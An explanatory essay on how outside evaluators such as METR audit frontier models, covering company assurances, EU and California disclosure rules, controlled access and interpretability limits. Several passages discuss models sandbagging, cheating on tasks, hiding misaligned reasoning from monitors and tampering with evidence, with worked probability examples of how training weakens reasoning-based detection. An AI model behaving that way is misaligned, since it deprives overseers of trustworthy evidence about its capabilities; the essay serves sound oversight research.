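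Brundage and colleagues classify audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. They describe four levels of assurance and think current practice reaches the lowest at best. As a near-term goal for leading developers, they recommend the second level, which involves more private information and less reliance on the company's statements. They do not think the top two levels are feasible yet, including the highest, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo, so they may have an interest in more auditing, although METR does not accept payment for its evaluations.

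### METR's review of GPT-5

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR assessed whether the model could contribute to a catastrophic loss of human control. METR tested the model's abilities, read its reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading.

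METR kept some of the checklist's details and exact wording out of its public report. Lucas Sato of METR said that it had also removed some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said that none of the omissions affected METR's conclusions, but readers cannot verify this from the public report.

METR published more about the assurances behind its next review, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It said that both reviews depended on OpenAI's statements about the models' expected capabilities, the pressures of training, elicitation, and what the models were able to access or do. For the later model, METR summarised these statements in a table, which can be condensed as follows:

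| OpenAI's assurance | Why METR needed it |
|---|---|
| Nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities | Otherwise a low score might hide an ability |
| Training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Otherwise innocent-looking reasoning would be weak evidence |
| The measured capabilities fitted the trend expected from the increase in training computation | A sudden jump might bring a new ability to deceive evaluators |
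| OpenAI had shared any techniques or tools known to improve performance drastically | Otherwise METR might have tested the model with poor equipment |
| OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the main results | METR could not see all of OpenAI's internal tests |
| The model did no security-critical work without some human oversight | Otherwise it might have had a chance to tamper with the evidence |

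None of these assurances describes the architecture. METR concluded that the design had not changed in a way that mattered for the risks it was assessing, but readers can follow its argument without knowing how many layers the model has.

METR had not verified the statements and assumed they were true. It could check other parts of its argument. For example, its estimate of the 50% time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes when METR counted cheating as success, and to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR left out seven faulty tasks. Neither change affected its conclusion. METR also found no sign of sandbagging in the model's reasoning, but called this evidence weak.

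The forecast also depended on OpenAI's statements. METR projected that, in an unfavourable case, OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too low for the catastrophes it had in mind. OpenAI had given METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit, so outsiders could not fully check them.

It is hard to say whether the forecast held, because METR used an updated set of tasks when it reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and its estimates varied widely depending on how it counted cheating.

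For that review, METR received the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, the unedited chain of thought, and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR still had black-box access to the model, supplemented by OpenAI's statements. It signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication, as they had for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

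METR now proposes to examine more directly what happens inside the companies. It wants to analyse incidents involving a developer's internal agents, and to assess whether training may hide evidence of worse misalignment and whether those agents could do serious harm without being caught. This would require company records as well as a model to test.

### Facts that change what a test result means

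#### Whether reasoning appears as text

When a language model writes out its reasoning, evaluators can read that as well as its answer. METR used an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning to look for deliberate underperformance, and the review also caught many cases of cheating.

In a separate study, METR gave models clues to problems they could not otherwise solve. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. This suggests that complicated scheming would be easier to detect than a simple decision to give a wrong answer, which a model might make without writing anything down.

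Architecture matters when evaluators rely on a model's written reasoning as evidence. If a developer built a model that did most of its reasoning in activations and never converted it into text, evaluators would lose that evidence, while the model's exam scores might stay the same or even improve. Evaluators would need to know about the new design, though not every detail of it, to recognize that their old method of checking no longer worked.

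#### Whether training penalised revealing thoughts

Readable reasoning is less informative if training has taught the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. A developer could accidentally do this by lowering the model's reward whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating. The model might then stop cheating, or it might continue without mentioning it.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is sandbagging, and that honest models never write anything suspicious. If a sandbagging model would reveal itself in its reasoning 90% of the time, a clean set of transcripts lowers that 5% to

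(0.05 × 0.1)/(0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%.

If training has reduced the chance that it reveals itself to 20%, the same transcripts leave the probability at

(0.05 × 0.8)/(0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95) ≈ 4%.

These figures are invented, but they show why METR asked about training pressure. The evaluator sees identical text in both cases and can tell only from the training history that it deserves less trust in one of them.

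#### What surrounds the model

A commercial product may include filters that block dangerous requests before they reach the model, or dangerous answers before they reach the user. If a model could help with 40% of a set of dangerous requests, and a filter stops 95% of them, an evaluator who tests the product will see it help with 0.4 × 0.05 = 2%. An unfiltered model that could help with only 2% of the requests would give the same result.

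The two products are equally safe as long as the filter works. If someone gets around the filter or steals the weights, the first model is twenty times as dangerous by this measure. Evaluators therefore ask for versions without guardrails to measure capability, and test the complete product to find out what ordinary users will get.

Evaluators also need to know which model answered. The name GPT-5 covered several models, and ChatGPT used a router to choose which one handled each request. METR tested gpt-5-thinking, as Sato confirmed when a reader asked. A result for that model does not automatically apply to the smaller or faster ones the router might choose.

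### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare the technical documentation listed in Annex XI. This includes the model's architecture, number of parameters, training method, main design choices, the origin and selection of its data, and the computation used. If a model poses "systemic risk", which broadly means that it could cause large-scale harm, the developer must also document its evaluation results and adversarial testing.

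Most of this information does not become public. National authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request it. The public gets a summary of the content used for training.

Annex XIII treats design information as evidence of capability. It lists criteria for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, training computation, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant level of capability if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × training tokens, a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need

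6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just over the limit. An outsider who knows neither number can't make this calculation, however many exam scores the developer publishes.

Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself, either when the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying or when it needs to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention weights, but its wording seems broad enough to include them.

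The EU's voluntary code of practice goes into more detail about outside evaluators. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluation teams should get the system prompt, training data, test sets and earlier results where appropriate to the risk and the method of testing. The code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. Evaluators monitoring a model after release should get access to its chain of thought and to the versions with the fewest safety measures. What evaluators receive depends largely on the meaning of "appropriate", and Charnock and colleagues accept that others may interpret the word differently.

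California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also disclose the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to publish the model's architecture, parameter count or training data. Developers can leave out trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe the nature of what they omit and keep the full version for five years.

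| Rule | Test results | Design information | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XI | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Yes | EU and national authorities, on request |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | Used as a criterion | Used as a criterion | The Commission, when it classifies a model |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The regulator can run its own tests | Access can include source code | The Commission and experts it appoints |
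| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes, where appropriate | The AI Office and outside evaluators |
| California, SB 53 | Summaries | No architecture or training data | The public |

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A company may use a model for months before releasing it, and a rule that applies only at release would not cover that period.

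Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU code scored only slightly higher on a transparency index than those that had not. The index counts mostly public information, whereas much of the information required by the code goes to regulators and evaluators, so the small difference does not show that the code has failed.

### Security, trade secrets and controlled access

Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its filters may learn how to get around them, and those findings would help an attacker if they leaked. A helpful-only model could assist with a cyberattack. Token probabilities can also reveal parts of the design, and Carlini and colleagues used them to measure the widths of OpenAI models. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

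These objections mainly concern publishing the information or handing over copies. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping the weights on the developer's servers and letting evaluators run approved operations through an interface. For documents, they suggest supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and non-disclosure agreements. Brundage and colleagues add that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. Companies in other industries already show confidential records to financial auditors and security testers.

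Some of the technical remedies are not ready for routine use. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, could let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs could let a developer prove a fact about a model without revealing anything else about it. Charnock and colleagues caution that these tools probably need to be less cumbersome and more efficient for large computations. Controlled access also takes staff time, and the employees who could set it up may already be busy with a release.

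Brundage and colleagues argue that more public disclosure would not be enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. An independent auditor could examine them and publish a conclusion. A hospital or an insurer that could not make sense of a technical report could use that conclusion, but would have to trust the auditor. That trust may be misplaced if the company pays the auditor, limits what it can see and approves what it publishes. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

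Confidentiality can also hide facts that would not help an attacker or a competitor. METR's public report includes OpenAI's assurance that training had put no direct pressure on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to hide its reasoning, and publishing this apparently did not endanger the company's secrets. A developer could publish similar assurances for every model. Outsiders still could not verify them, but they would know what the developer had claimed and could hold it to that claim later.

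### What access to the weights leaves unexplained

Even a regulator with access to all of a model's weights would have trouble working out why it behaves as it does. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. They warn that what they call the "interpretability gap", the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, may widen as models grow.

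Researchers have sometimes expected too much from methods that made a model look understandable. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the Transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to control how much the processing of each token draws on the others. Other researchers then made visual maps of attention to explain models' outputs, but critics questioned whether these maps were adequate explanations. Probes led to a similar debate.

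By mid-2024, researchers could apply sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters. Ideally, only a few of the features they list are active at a time, but more than one list can fit the same activations. Suppose that a layer has two activations, and that three prompts produce (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). One analyst could say that there are two features:

A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), so the third prompt contains A + B.

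Another could add a third feature:

C = (1, 1), so the third prompt contains C alone.

Both accounts reproduce all the activations exactly. If A means chemistry and B means a request for instructions, the first analyst sees an ordinary combination of topics in the third prompt, while the second may see a separate concept of a dangerous recipe. Barez and colleagues discuss this kind of identifiability problem as a weakness of sparse autoencoders. They also discuss instability, in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features in the same model.

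Researchers can choose between such accounts by changing the activations and seeing what the model does. If removing C stops the model from giving dangerous recipes but leaves its other chemistry answers unchanged, the second account becomes more plausible. But the experiment covers only the prompts the researchers try, so it has the same limit as any finite set of tests.

Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current methods of this kind can catch the failures that behavioural tests miss. They also warn that a partial explanation can create false confidence. The disappointing results of the white-box tools in AuditBench partly support this caution.

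Evaluators can benefit from access to a model's weights even if they do not understand them. In the sandbagging experiments, researchers brought out hidden abilities by fine-tuning on a single correct solution, without interpreting any activations. A developer could let outside evaluators do the same through an interface, without giving them a copy of the model.
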